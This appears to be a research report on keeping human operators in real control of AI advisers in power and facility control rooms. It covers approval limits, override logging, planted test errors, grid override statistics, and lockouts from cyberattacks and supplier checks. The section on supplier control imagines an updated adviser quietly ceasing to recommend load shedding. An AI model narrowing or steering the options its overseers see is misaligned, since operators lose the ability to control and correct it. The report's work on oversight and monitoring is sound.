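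Confidence figures have somewhat better support. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly a simulator with a decision aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw its confidence change as they flew. Pilots who saw the changing figure stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that when people predicted strangers' incomes with an AI, confidence figures helped them judge when to rely on it but didn't make their final decisions more accurate. They suggest that people also need knowledge the AI lacks. If an operator sees "60% confident" and has no other reading to consult, she knows she should worry but can't tell what to do.

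The confidence figure can also be wrong. An adviser whose only sensor has failed may report 95% confidence because it can't detect the failure. Engineers can check confidence figures against results. About 45 of 50 recommendations marked "90%" should turn out to be right. If only 35 are, the figure is misleading, and the screen shouldn't show it until somebody has corrected it.

### A second approver, training and a limit on approvals

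A second approver seems an obvious safeguard, but Skitka's pairs of students made about as many errors as people working alone. Cymek (2018) also found that people who shared the job of monitoring automation checked it less, so that pairs gained little. The arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose each of two people catches a quarter of the wrong recommendations and rejects 5% of the right ones. If they judge independently and either can refuse, then:

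share of errors caught = 1 − 0.75 × 0.75 = 44%

share of good advice rejected = 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.8%

If the second person trusts the first, the share of errors caught stays at 25%, so the second should see the readings and decide before learning what the first decided. For the adviser that makes 200 recommendations a week, two independent approvers would stop an average of 1.75 errors instead of 1, but they would also reject about 19 good recommendations instead of 10. A second approver is therefore worthwhile for the hospital's breaker but wasteful for routine setpoints.

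Training with deliberately wrong advice makes people check more. In the process-control experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, some students received wrong diagnoses during training, while others only heard that wrong diagnoses could happen. The students who had received them later checked more of the relevant readings, but still not all. The experiment was too small to establish whether they also followed bad advice less often.

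Short, repeated practice may suit a control room better than a single course. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching for rare targets missed fewer of them after brief bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback. An operator could start each shift with ten minutes in a simulator, judging recommendations, half of them wrong. This might also make her too suspicious of good recommendations, so the trainer should measure needless rejections as well.

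A limit on approvals per hour deals with workload, and an employer can derive one from the time a proper check takes:

approvals per hour = minutes available for checking / minutes per check

If an operator can spend 30 minutes of each hour checking recommendations, and each takes 7 minutes, they can check at most four an hour. The base's 200 recommendations a week average only 1.2 an hour, but they won't arrive evenly, so the employer has to decide beforehand what happens when a fifth arrives within an hour. A minor setpoint change can wait or follow a preauthorised rule, while a recommendation about the hospital should replace a less important one in the queue.

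Limits on approvals have a precedent in medicine, where American rules let a laboratory technologist examine at most 100 cervical smear slides by eye in 24 hours. For control rooms, the engineering association EEMUA suggests an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes per operator in normal running. Alarms far exceed that rate in emergencies. Choi and colleagues estimate, from the size of the Texas network, that its operators could have faced more than 100,000 alarms a day during the 2021 winter storm, compared with about 1,000 on an average day. A limit on approvals therefore works only if the software also holds back minor recommendations when alarms surge. Even then, the limit doesn't make an operator any more suspicious of the recommendations she does review.

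Most of these experiments ran for a session or two, but an operator may approve advice for years. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments for people who use an algorithm repeatedly. A utility would need evidence from such experiments to know whether a remedy still works once operators are used to it.

### Starting with alerts only

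A company can also introduce the adviser in stages and measure its errors before anyone depends on it. In the pilot that Yousef described in The Military Engineer, engineers at an unnamed base validated the AI offline before it issued any alerts, and they used the staff's 90-day review to adjust the alert thresholds and refine the model. The base then extended the AI to heating, cooling and other building systems, and energy use in the areas concerned fell by more than 10%.

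Starting with alerts is sound, because a false alert wastes an hour of a technician's time but doesn't cut anyone's power. But without error rates, another base can't use the pilot to decide when its own AI is ready to do more than send alerts. Reviewing every alert also can't reveal faults the AI missed, so staff would have to find those by comparing the alerts with the maintenance records.

Ninety days is short for rare events. A fault that occurs on average once a year has only about a 22% chance of occurring in that time. If the AI makes no errors in a series of independent cases, then with 95% confidence:

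highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / number of cases

Showing that the adviser's error rate is below 2% takes about 150 cases without an error. The base's adviser makes that many routine recommendations in less than a week. If it recommends cutting off the hospital once a month, collecting 150 cases would take more than 12 years. For such advice the base has to rely on simulated cases, and it should keep the approval requirement however well the pilot goes.

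Yousef suggests that automation can increase as trust builds. Trust is a poor criterion, since people also come to trust an adviser whose errors they haven't noticed. It would be better to set the required number of cases and the acceptable error rate for each type of action before the pilot starts. An intermediate stage is also useful, in which the adviser records its recommendation out of the operator's sight while she makes her own decision. An engineer compares the two afterwards to see how often they differ, without the adviser having influenced her. The adviser should return to this stage after a major update to its model.

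### What to log

An outsider, such as a regulator or an accident investigator, can't tell a considered approval from a routine click if the log contains only the word "accepted". Here are invented figures for two operators who each reviewed 500 real recommendations and 20 planted errors:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to decide | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Real recommendations rejected | 5% | 5% |
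| Planted errors caught | 15 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

The two operators' times and rejection rates are identical, but only Operator A seems to distinguish good advice from bad. Operator B catches 5% of the planted errors, the same share she would catch by rejecting one recommendation in twenty at random.

The time an operator takes to decide is informative mainly when it is very short. Nobody can compare two temperatures, look at a network diagram and judge the effect on the housing in two seconds, so a hundred two-second approvals in a row are strong evidence that the operator is consenting out of routine. A long time proves little, because she may have been on the telephone. The log should therefore also record which displays she opened, although that can't show whether she understood them.

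A rejection rate of zero is suspicious if the adviser is known to make mistakes. If 98% of 500 recommendations are correct, about ten are wrong, and an operator who rejected none missed them all. A rate above zero doesn't show whether she rejected the right ones. Her reasons are more informative. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed proposed switching plans to operators and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They turned the answers into constraints for the software. A control room could similarly ask for a reason after every refusal, with a few standard answers and space for a sentence. The answers could be used to improve the adviser and would also provide evidence about the operator.

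If the operator enters her judgement before seeing the AI's advice, the log can record when she changes her mind. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) used this measure in an experiment on cybersecurity alerts, counting each time a participant changed an initial judgement after reading the AI's explanation. A change can be for better or worse, so once a technician has inspected the bearing, an engineer can count how often the advice moved the operator from wrong to right and how often from right to wrong.

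Planting errors in the AI's recommendations is the most direct way to test whether an operator catches bad advice. Airport security already does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and telling the screener afterwards. In a control room, a separate program has to intercept any approval of a planted recommendation before it reaches a breaker, then immediately tell the operator it was a test. Nobody should plant errors during a disturbance. If the program can't be guaranteed to stop every such approval, the tests belong in a simulator, although operators will probably be more alert there than on a normal shift.

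Catching 15 out of 20 test errors is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%, and at one test a week it takes almost five months to collect 20 results. The test also covers only errors that somebody thought of. If an employer punishes operators for missing test errors, they can protect themselves by refusing more good advice.

To find out whether the operator's refusals were justified, the company has to follow up on the advice she rejected. A technician can inspect the bearing the next day, and a grid company can replay the recorded conditions in a simulator with the rejected plan in place. An inspection can show fairly clearly whether the diagnosis was right, but the action is harder to judge. If the operator refused to disconnect the housing but reduced the generator's load another way, and the generator survived, the adviser may still have been right about the danger.

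A control room that followed up only on the AI recommendations its operators refused would miss the wrong ones they accepted. US rules for cervical smears require laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of the cases that technologists judged normal. A control room could similarly have an engineer recheck a random tenth of accepted recommendations. The engineer would use the readings that were on the screen at the time and would not see the operator's decision until after making their own.

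## Do human overrides improve the result?

Suppose the AI adviser at the hypothetical base is right 98% of the time, and the operator working alone would be right 90% of the time. If she can reject any recommendation, she might catch the 2% that are wrong, but she might also replace good advice with worse decisions of her own. The main argument against a wide right to override is that a larger share of a person's overrides will be mistakes as the software improves.

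Experiments from outside the energy sector mostly support the argument. Records from real grids are harder to interpret, because most interventions in them don't involve a person doubting the software's judgement.

### People with AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

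It mattered a lot which of the two was better. Where people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI alone beat people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study, which used the same screen, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
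|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Researchers suspect that people who are worse than an AI adviser at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. If that holds in control rooms, operators' overrides help most on the tasks where the adviser is weakest, and a base has the least reason to buy an adviser for those tasks.

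The type of task also mattered. When people chose between fixed options, the human-AI combination scored 0.27 below the better of the two working alone. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it scored 0.19 above, although that gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Accepting or refusing a switching action is a choice between fixed options. Drafting a plan to restore power after a blackout would be closer to creation, so an operator and an AI might do better together on that task.

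Newer AI doesn't seem to have removed the loss. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a software-updated follow-up from the same research group, finds that people with AI perform 0.35 below the better of the person or the AI alone, based on 171 results, and 0.53 above people alone, based on 1,955. *Confirmation bias* (2025) had pointed out that the original analysis found no overall effect among its experiments from 2022 and 2023. That suggested the problem might be fading, but the follow-up gives little support for this.

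*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) makes a better objection, which is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. An operator who works with the same AI for years might learn this, but only if someone tells her afterwards whether the advice she rejected was right. Few control rooms are set up to do that.

There are also two reasons not to apply these averages directly to override rights. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision in every case, which is closer to approving each action than to overriding the AI a few times a month. The comparison is also harsh, because the researchers could see from the results whether the person or the AI was better. An employer has to choose beforehand, and nobody knows which will do better on a fault that has never happened.

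Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance, giving some parts to people and others to the AI. The combination came out 0.22 ahead, but with so few experiments this could easily be chance.

### How often grid operators depart from the software

Grid operators in California and Great Britain publish figures for how often their staff depart from the cheapest plan. Their software is mostly an optimiser working under rules that engineers wrote, so the figures are evidence about overriding software in general, not about overriding learned advisers or language models.

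The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) manages most of California's grid, and its market software decides which power plants run. If an operator thinks the software's plan leaves a reliability problem unsolved, she can order a plant to start or change its output, which CAISO calls an exceptional dispatch. Energy from these orders met 0.41% of demand in 2025, up from 0.34% in 2024, according to the *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) by CAISO's market monitoring department. The extra payments came to about $8.4 million, roughly 0.1% of the $8.45 billion wholesale cost of supplying the area.

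Operators can also change the demand forecast that the software uses. Between 6 and 7 p.m. they raised it by an average of about 1,400 MW in the market that runs every 15 minutes, but by only about 430 MW in the one that runs every 5 minutes. The larger increase looks more like a precaution than a correction, because the two figures should be closer if operators were just fixing a poor forecast. Overstating demand makes the software keep more plants ready, but it also contributes to higher prices in the 15-minute market, a cost that the $8.4 million doesn't include.

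CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026) says better processes have reduced these adjustments and lowered costs. The monitoring department's figures partly support this. The evening peak in the adjustments was about 400 MW lower than in 2023 and 2024, but the morning peak rose from about 70 MW to 770 MW.

In Great Britain, the National Energy System Operator (NESO) pays companies to raise or lower their output at short notice. Its control engineers "skip" a battery or power plant when they pass over its offer and accept a more expensive one. *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, by NESO's director of system operations, Craig Dyke, reports that the skip rate fell from 43% in January 2025 to 32% in December. Batteries are skipped slightly more often than average. Their rate fell from 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% in the first half of 2026, according to ESS News'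 *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026).

NESO's target skip rate for January to June 2026 was 30%. NESO reports that the rate for all technologies was 39% in July. Some of the improvement may therefore not have lasted, although one month is weak evidence. NESO estimates that skips cost £2.9 million a month, or about £35 million a year.

### Most departures aren't disagreements

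These rates, especially the British ones, make it look as if people constantly second-guess the cost order. The reasons behind them are mostly duller.

In California, 59% of the energy from exceptional dispatch came from plants that operators ordered to run at minimum output. Much of this was for voltage support, because the day-ahead software doesn't directly model every reliability requirement. Operators who start a plant for this reason are meeting a requirement left out of the software's problem, not disputing its solution. Another 28% was energy that the software would probably have bought anyway. The remaining 13%, about 0.05% of demand, came from plants that cost more than the market price, most often to test new plants that hadn't yet started commercial operation.

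CAISO's operators also block instructions before they reach the plants. A faulty measurement can cause the software to tell a generator to shut down when it is still needed. Shutdowns made up about 63% of the start, stop and mode-change instructions that operators blocked in CAISO's area in 2025. The software also handles pumped-storage plants poorly because its model leaves out some of how they work. Operators can block an entire five-minute plan too, and CAISO reports that many of these blocks prevented later price corrections. This is the best evidence in either country's records that particular overrides were right.

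NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes* examines why skips happen. Analysts tested 25 hypotheses, the main ones by April 2026, and compared more than 8,000 combinations of possible causes. They rated each cause as weak, moderate or strong, with weak meaning roughly that it changed the skip rate by less than 0.5% and strong that it changed it by more than 2%. They rated the choices of individual engineers as a weak cause, and an engineer's total experience was also only weakly related to skips.

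The strong causes were these:

| Cause | Why a cheap battery appears to lose out |
|---|---|
| Frequency response | The battery has to keep capacity free to correct the grid's frequency, which the old method counted as a skip |
| Reserve services | NESO already pays the battery to stand by |
| Zones | An engineer working on one group of units accepts a dearer offer while a cheaper one sits in another group |

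The first two are faults in the measure more than in the decisions. The third is a real inefficiency, but it comes from how NESO divides the work. NESO groups units partly to keep each engineer's workload manageable and partly to suit its dispatch software. The software's advice was a moderate cause of skips, so engineers probably skipped some batteries because they followed it.

Automation made it easier to use batteries, which are often small and numerous, because sending fifty instructions by hand takes much longer than telephoning one large power station. In December 2023 the system operator introduced the Open Balancing Platform, which can instruct many batteries at once. Technical problems halted bulk instructions within weeks, but they resumed in January 2024. About half of the batteries' dispatched energy then went through the platform, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Great Britain's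 battery fleet dispatching 47% more energy after changes*. Energy-Storage.news also reported that, before the platform, a trade body had put the skip rate for large batteries at 80% and blamed old computers and manual processes. That figure isn't comparable with today's 38% because the trade body used a different method. Dyke says the volume of battery dispatch has grown more than tenfold since the launch, but the battery fleet has grown too, so the platform doesn't explain all of the increase.

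People also contributed to the improvement. NESO planned to have a battery dispatch engineer on duty around the clock. Modo Energy's *NESO Roadmap 2026* describes a further step, planned from April 2026, in which engineers set the limit on how much power may flow through a bottleneck and an optimiser chooses the cheapest units within that limit. The engineer would still decide how much risk to take, but no longer which of several hundred batteries should supply the next megawatt. The pooled experiments hardly tested this division of labour.

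### Three Mile Island: overriding a machine that was right

The worst override in the history of American nuclear power happened at the Three Mile Island plant on 28 March 1979. At about four in the morning, the plant lost the pumps that fed water to its steam generators. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but its relief valve stuck open and let water escape. About two minutes later, emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the lost water.

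A gauge showed operators that the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, was high and rising. They had been trained never to let the system fill completely, so within a few minutes they shut off one pump and cut back the flow from the other. But steam forming in the reactor was pushing water up into the tank, so the gauge rose while the core was losing its cooling. About half the core melted.

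The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island concluded that if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, the accident would have been relatively insignificant. This is one of the clearest cases of people making things worse by overriding automation. It also counts against the usual defence of override rights, that people are most valuable in rare and confusing situations, because this situation was both and the simple automatic rule would have done better than the licensed operators.

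But another human decision stopped the leak. More than two hours in, a supervisor who had recently arrived suspected the relief valve, and someone closed a second valve behind it. Nothing in the plant would have closed that valve automatically. The core would probably have survived if the operators had been unable to control the emergency pumps, but if they had been unable to control anything, the plant would have kept losing water through the open relief valve and relying on the pumps to replace it.

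After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let operators keep the authority to stop automatically started injection. But it told plants of the same make to leave injection running until certain conditions held, such as reactor water at least 50°F below its boiling point. Before stopping the pumps, operators had to check a measurement that would have exposed the mistake made at Three Mile Island. This limit was a procedure for operators to follow, not software that blocked their commands.

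### Would a grid with more AI and fewer people do worse?

In RAND's simulations, a grid's performance slipped as more of its operators gained AI. The working paper behind the simulations supports a narrower conclusion than that human judgement keeps a grid stable.

Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, adapted an existing mathematical model. Its "operators" aren't people in a control room. They are generating companies, which choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which choose how much demand to serve. At each step the program picks one of them at random and lets it change its choice, unless a simulated communications fault has cut it off. Options with a higher payoff are more likely:

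chance of choosing an option ∝ exp(T × payoff)

A higher T makes each operator more likely to choose the best option, but they can still choose any other, so each occasionally chooses badly. The measure of success adds up the operators' benefits and costs and subtracts a heavy penalty when supply and demand don't match.

The researchers gave AI to between one and twelve operators of each kind, and also to six operators of only one kind. They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each case. They tested four advantages that AI might bring: a wider choice of options, faster decisions, more reliable communications, and a greater chance of picking the best option. Only the wider choice of options caused the slip. It let operators with AI jump to any output, while operators without it could consider only outputs near their current one.

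For example, one of the base's generators runs at 2 MW and can produce anything from 1 to 3.5 MW. If an operator without AI can change its output by only 0.5 MW at a time, a bad choice is off by at most 0.5 MW, and a neighbouring operator can make up for it at the next step. With AI, a bad choice can be off by 1.5 MW, which may be more than the next operator can correct. The simulated grid tended to reach its best result and stay there when a few operators had AI, but when many did, more of the runs fell into a much worse state and rarely recovered.

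So the operators without AI steadied the grid by moving in small steps, not by understanding it better. When the researchers gave nobody the wide choice, the grid was stable but settled at a somewhat lower level than with a few AI users. The model includes no overrides, so it can't show whether they help. Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight or limits on AI, but their results support only the limits. An engineer could get the same steadiness by capping how fast a setpoint may change.

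The paper is also exploratory. RAND hadn't formally peer reviewed it, the team couldn't fully reproduce the results of the model they started from, and the model doesn't include overloaded lines or cascading failures.

### A right kept for rare cases

A defender of override rights can point out that the costs of overrides are much easier to count than the benefits. CAISO can add up what it paid for exceptional dispatch, but nobody can count the blackouts it may have prevented. In July 2026, NESO's control room skipped 39% of the cheaper options and had no serious deviation in frequency or voltage. The record would look the same whether the reserves that engineers held back prevented one or July was quiet.

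A right can also be worth keeping when most uses of it lose money. California's $8.4 million a year would be a fair price if it prevented one billion-dollar blackout about every 119 years. For the base, suppose the operator overrides the adviser 500 times a year and each override wastes an average of $200 in fuel. Once in ten years she prevents a $5 million loss. Once in twenty years she causes one, as the operators at Three Mile Island did on a far larger scale. Per year:

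ordinary overrides = −500 × $200 = −$100,000

disasters prevented = $5 million / 10 = +$500,000

disasters caused = −$5 million / 20 = −$250,000

The operator's right to override the AI is worth $150,000 a year, even though almost all her overrides are mistakes. If she caused disasters as often as she prevented them, the right would cost $100,000 a year. Whether overrides improve the result therefore depends almost entirely on how many of these rare disasters they prevent for each one they cause, and nobody has measured that ratio for grid or plant operators.

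The little evidence on unfamiliar cases isn't encouraging. *Confirmation bias* describes work by Liu and colleagues (2021), who tested people working with AI on examples unlike those the AI had learned from. On three difficult tasks, the people and AI together did no better than the AI alone. The participants weren't trained operators, and they had no alarm panel, telephone or colleague at the plant to consult. I would not rely on the study to predict results in a control room, but anyone who assumes that people will correct the AI in unfamiliar conditions would need better evidence to the contrary.

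A base doesn't have to choose between the right and the waste. The operator in the example could keep her power to override everything, and simply stop using it for small setpoint changes where the adviser has a better record. That would save most of the $100,000 and leave the rare cases alone. (She would still need regular practice, or the right will fail her when she needs it.)

### Telling a good override from a bad one

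A log that counts overrides doesn't show which ones were worth making. The evidence that would show it depends on the reason for the override:

| Reason | Example | Evidence that she was right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | The software shuts down a generator because of a failed sensor | The corrected reading leads the software to a different plan |
| Missing rule | The software ignores a voltage limit | A simulation without her action breaks the limit |
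| Insurance | She holds extra reserve for the evening | The risk of a shortage was high enough to justify the cost |
| Different judgement | She thinks the bearing will last another hour | Her predictions beat the adviser's over many cases |

The first two are fairly easy to check, and engineers should treat them as faults to repair. If operators start the same plant every summer to control voltage, engineers should add a voltage limit to the software rather than rely on operators to remember it. NESO made this kind of repair when it stopped counting frequency response as a skip in its analysis.

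Insurance is harder to judge, because an operator can be right to hold reserve that she never uses. It is worth holding if:

chance of a shortage > cost of the reserve / cost of a shortage

Suppose extra reserve costs $20,000 an evening and a shortage would cost $20 million. Holding the reserve is worth the money if the chance of a shortage that evening is above one in a thousand. At one in a thousand, the chance of a full year without a shortage is 69%. A manager who tells the operator to stop because the reserve went unused for twelve months is therefore relying on very little evidence. To judge the operator's decisions, an analyst needs the forecasts she had at the time and a record of how far off such forecasts have been in the past.

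When an operator overrides the software because her judgement differs, she should record what she expects to happen if its plan is followed, for example "the second generator will overload within ten minutes". An engineer can check that prediction by replaying the rejected plan in a simulator, once with the information the operator had and once with what turned out to be true. At Three Mile Island, a replay with the operators' information would have shown how misleading the gauge was, and one with the true conditions would have shown the damage.

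Comparing hours with overrides to hours without them isn't enough to show whether overrides help, because operators intervene more when conditions are bad. CAISO's operators did so during a heatwave in May 2025 and on two days of unusually low solar output in March. The hours with overrides would look worse even if every override had helped.

For minor decisions, a base could avoid this problem with a trial. When the operator wants to correct a routine setpoint, the computer decides at random whether her value or the adviser's takes effect, unless she marks the correction as essential. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of cases needed in each group:

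cases per group ≈ 16 × (typical variation / difference to detect)²

If fuel costs typically vary by $100 from case to case and the base wants to detect a difference of $20, it needs 400 cases in each group. At 11 rejections a week, as in the earlier example, collecting them would take almost a year and a half. Nobody could run such a trial on the hospital's breaker, so decisions of that kind would again have to be tested on simulated cases.

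## What can leave an operator with the right to override but not the means?

An operator can have an undisputed right to override and still be unable to use it. Her screens may go dark, all her machines may fail at once, the manufacturer may have locked the equipment, or she may have forgotten how to run it by hand. Few of the known cases involve AI, but an AI controller would depend on the same screens, networks and suppliers.

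### Ukraine, December 2015: operators lose their screens

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, operators at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies watched their cursors move without their input as substations shut down. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the operators lost control of their workstations and then couldn't log back in. At 6 p.m. one control centre lost its backup power, and its staff could no longer see the state of their network. At one company, customers also struggled to get through by telephone to report outages.

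About 225,000 customers lost power, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a US government account based mainly on interviews with the companies' staff. The US government later attributed the attack to the Russian state. At 6 p.m. the operators still had authority over their breakers, but they could not exercise it from their desks.

Crews restored power by driving to the substations, switching them from automatic to manual and closing the breakers by hand, according to a January 2016 analysis of the attack by SANS, an American cybersecurity training organisation. All customers had power again within three to six hours. One company, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations from about 3.30 p.m. and had restored power to all its customers by 6.56 p.m. SEL, which makes protective relays, puts the total at more than 50 substations beyond remote control and over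 130 MW of lost demand.

The speed of this kind of recovery depends mostly on the number of crews:

hours to restore = substations × hours per visit / crews

If each visit takes 40 minutes including the drive, one crew needs 20 hours to cover 30 substations, and five crews need four hours. At the hypothetical base, one technician could visit five breakers in 75 minutes, at 15 minutes each. She would need a paper copy of the commander's ranking to know which breaker to visit first, because the electronic copy is in the failed system.

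Manual operation can also last much longer than the blackout. The hardest-hit Ukrainian companies spent months in manual mode because they couldn't trust their networks. Suppose the base needs people at three posts around the clock to do what its software did. A week has 168 hours, so each post takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and three posts take about 13 people, with no allowance for sickness. A base with one operator on the night shift could manage that for a weekend, but for a month it would need an agreement to borrow staff from the utility or other bases.

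*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, rates the outage's impact as low on a national scale. It also helped that the weather was mild for December and that staff could still run a network without central control. SANS warns that utilities more reliant on automation may not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way.

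CISA advises companies to plan for safe operation on the assumption that the control system "is actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". This assumes something worse than a crashed computer. If a technician closes a breaker while the control system can still command it, the system may open it again, so she should switch the breaker to local control first. The independent manual controls described earlier make this possible, provided that somebody can reach them.

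A screen that shows false information is worse than a blank one, because an operator who sees a blank screen at least knows to look elsewhere. She can check some of the information easily, for example by phoning the hospital if the screen shows that it has power. SANS and E-ISAC also recommend working out how many spare communication devices a company needs, since it can't return to remote control until it has replaced the damaged ones.

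### August 2026: freezers fail at several bases

Starting on 26 August 2026, refrigeration failed at commissaries, the grocery stores on American military bases. Fort Huachuca in Arizona reported an overnight equipment failure in which "ALL freezers went into defrost mode" and all the frozen food spoiled. Naval Station Newport in Rhode Island and Fort Irwin in California limited their stores to dry goods.

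Officials have still not given a cause. In its first statement, the Defense Department acknowledged only "a possible refrigeration disruption" (Military Times, *DoD confirms ‘refrigeration disruption’ at military commissaries*, 2026). Parry's *Pentagon Cyber Command Freezer Probe Explained* (2026) counts at least six affected bases and reports that by 29 October the Pentagon was treating the failures as suspected cyberattacks. Officials had not said publicly whether the failures were deliberate, who might have caused them or which make of controller the stores used. The department says its criminal investigators are leading a joint inquiry (TechRadar, *Trust us when we say it was 'spoiled'*, 2026). None of these statements mentions AI, although the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon’s freezer mystery holds a warning about military AI* draws a lesson about military automation from the failures.

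The word "ALL" is informative even without a known cause. Suppose a store has ten freezers, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given night. If failures were unrelated, the chance of all ten failing that night would be 1 in 10³⁰. Fort Huachuca's freezers therefore almost certainly failed for a shared reason, which could have been a controller, a defrost schedule, a software update or an intruder. The link between bases is less certain, because once a few stores had reported failures, people elsewhere were more likely to report ordinary breakdowns.

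The staff still had the right to turn a freezer back to cooling, but they were probably at home in bed. Suppose a freezer at −18°C starts to defrost at 11 p.m. and warms by 3°C an hour. It would reach 0°C at 5 a.m., before the store opens. A thermometer with an alarm set at −12°C would wake someone at 1 a.m., with four hours left to act. The thermometer must not depend on the freezer's own controller, or one fault could both start the defrost and silence the alarm.

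CISA and four other agencies gave similar advice on 5 November, when they warned that attackers were targeting refrigeration controllers around the world. They told operators to take the controllers off the public internet, set limits that keep equipment within a safe range, and create alerts for any deviation, according to Help Net Security's *US agencies warn attackers are targeting refrigeration systems* (2026). They also warned that staff might be unable to see current temperatures. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems* reports that the warning followed incidents in several European countries since 11 October. The warning doesn't establish what happened at the commissaries in August.

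A power system can have the same weakness. If the command centre and the hospital use the same model of cooling controller, a single bad update could stop the cooling in both, and a lone technician can only be in one building at a time. The base could install each update in the least important building first and wait a week before installing it elsewhere. That would contain an honest mistake but wouldn't stop an intruder. Buying different controllers for the two buildings would also help against some intruders, but the base would need two sets of spare parts and twice the training.

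### Inverters that stopped working in November 2024

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that buildings use. In November 2024, inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working for some American owners and displayed a message to contact the dealer.

heise online's *Photovoltaics* gives both companies' accounts. Deye denied that it had remotely controlled the inverters. It said that they regularly check their own authorisation, that the check had failed without any human involvement, and that only a few units were affected, all in the United States. Its contracts barred distributors from selling these models there because they lacked American safety certification. Sol-Ark, which sells inverters with Deye hardware under its own brand, said the locked units weren't its products and that it had "no control over Deye's actions".

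Deye's account may be true, and it would matter for deciding who was at fault, but it makes little difference to an owner without power. Whether an employee or a routine automatic check shut down the inverter, the supplier's rule took priority over the owner's command, and the owner had no way to reverse it. According to *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, a post on the personal blog BornCity, inverters without an internet connection kept working. Other products may instead lock when they can't reach the supplier. That would be worse for a base, because a storm that cuts off the main grid can also cut off the internet.

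A buyer can test for this before relying on the equipment. If the inverter checks its authorisation every 30 days, the base should disconnect it from all outside networks and run it for at least 31 days. The contract should require the supplier to disclose every function that can stop the equipment, because the buyer needs to know the interval between checks to decide how long the test should last.

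Governments have focused more on where inverters come from. Manufacturers build in remote access for updates and maintenance, which utilities usually block with a firewall, according to a May 2025 Reuters report carried by TechCentral. Two unnamed people told Reuters that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. The Federal Communications Commission has since added foreign-produced inverters to its Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk. According to SunSpec, a solar industry body, an inverter generally counts as domestic if it is made in the United States and at least 65% of its components by cost are American, rising to 75% in 2029. The rule may reduce the risk of foreign interference, but an authorisation check can lock an owner out just as completely when both the check and the inverter are American.

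### Who should own the software around the model?

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, make a broader argument about AI suppliers. A state can keep a person in the loop, they argue, and still lose control if a supplier determines which options that person sees. Their example is the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models, especially for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. They divide control into six elements, which would apply to the base's AI adviser roughly as follows:

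| Element | Question for the base |
|---|---|
| Policy | Which decisions may the adviser's output inform? |
| Routing | Which model handles a task, and what takes over if it fails? |
| Version | Who decides when to update the model or go back to the old one? |
| Constraint | Who sets the cases in which it refuses, or passes the matter to a superior? |
| Audit | Who holds the records? |
| Action | Who gives final approval? |

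An approval right covers only the last row. If the supplier controls the other five, an update could make the adviser stop recommending load shedding, and the operator would go on approving its remaining recommendations.

Wei and Shu propose treating the model as a replaceable part. The state would own the surrounding software that chooses between models, applies the rules, keeps the logs and requires human approval, and a commercial model would only supply analysis to that software. They suggest that a base could test any supplier by asking whether the mission can continue if the company changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification.

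The argument is conceptual, with no experiment to support it, and concerns military AI in general. The paper also promotes a design called the Energetic Paradigm but withholds how it works, so outsiders can't check whether it does what the paper promises. Replacing a model is also harder than replacing a pump. A new model makes different mistakes, so the operator's sense of when to doubt the old one may mislead her. A second model is therefore a real replacement only if the base has already tested it as thoroughly as the first. If the model only gives advice, a simpler fallback is to work without it for a while.

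Suppliers also have good reasons to keep some control. They usually know the equipment better than its owners do, and owners often neglect it. Hackers disrupted refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets in October 2026. Danfoss, whose controllers were among those affected, said many of its units ran outdated firmware or were past their supported life. A base that takes responsibility for software versions also has to fix them. Keeping the same version for five years because the operators like it leaves every known flaw in place.

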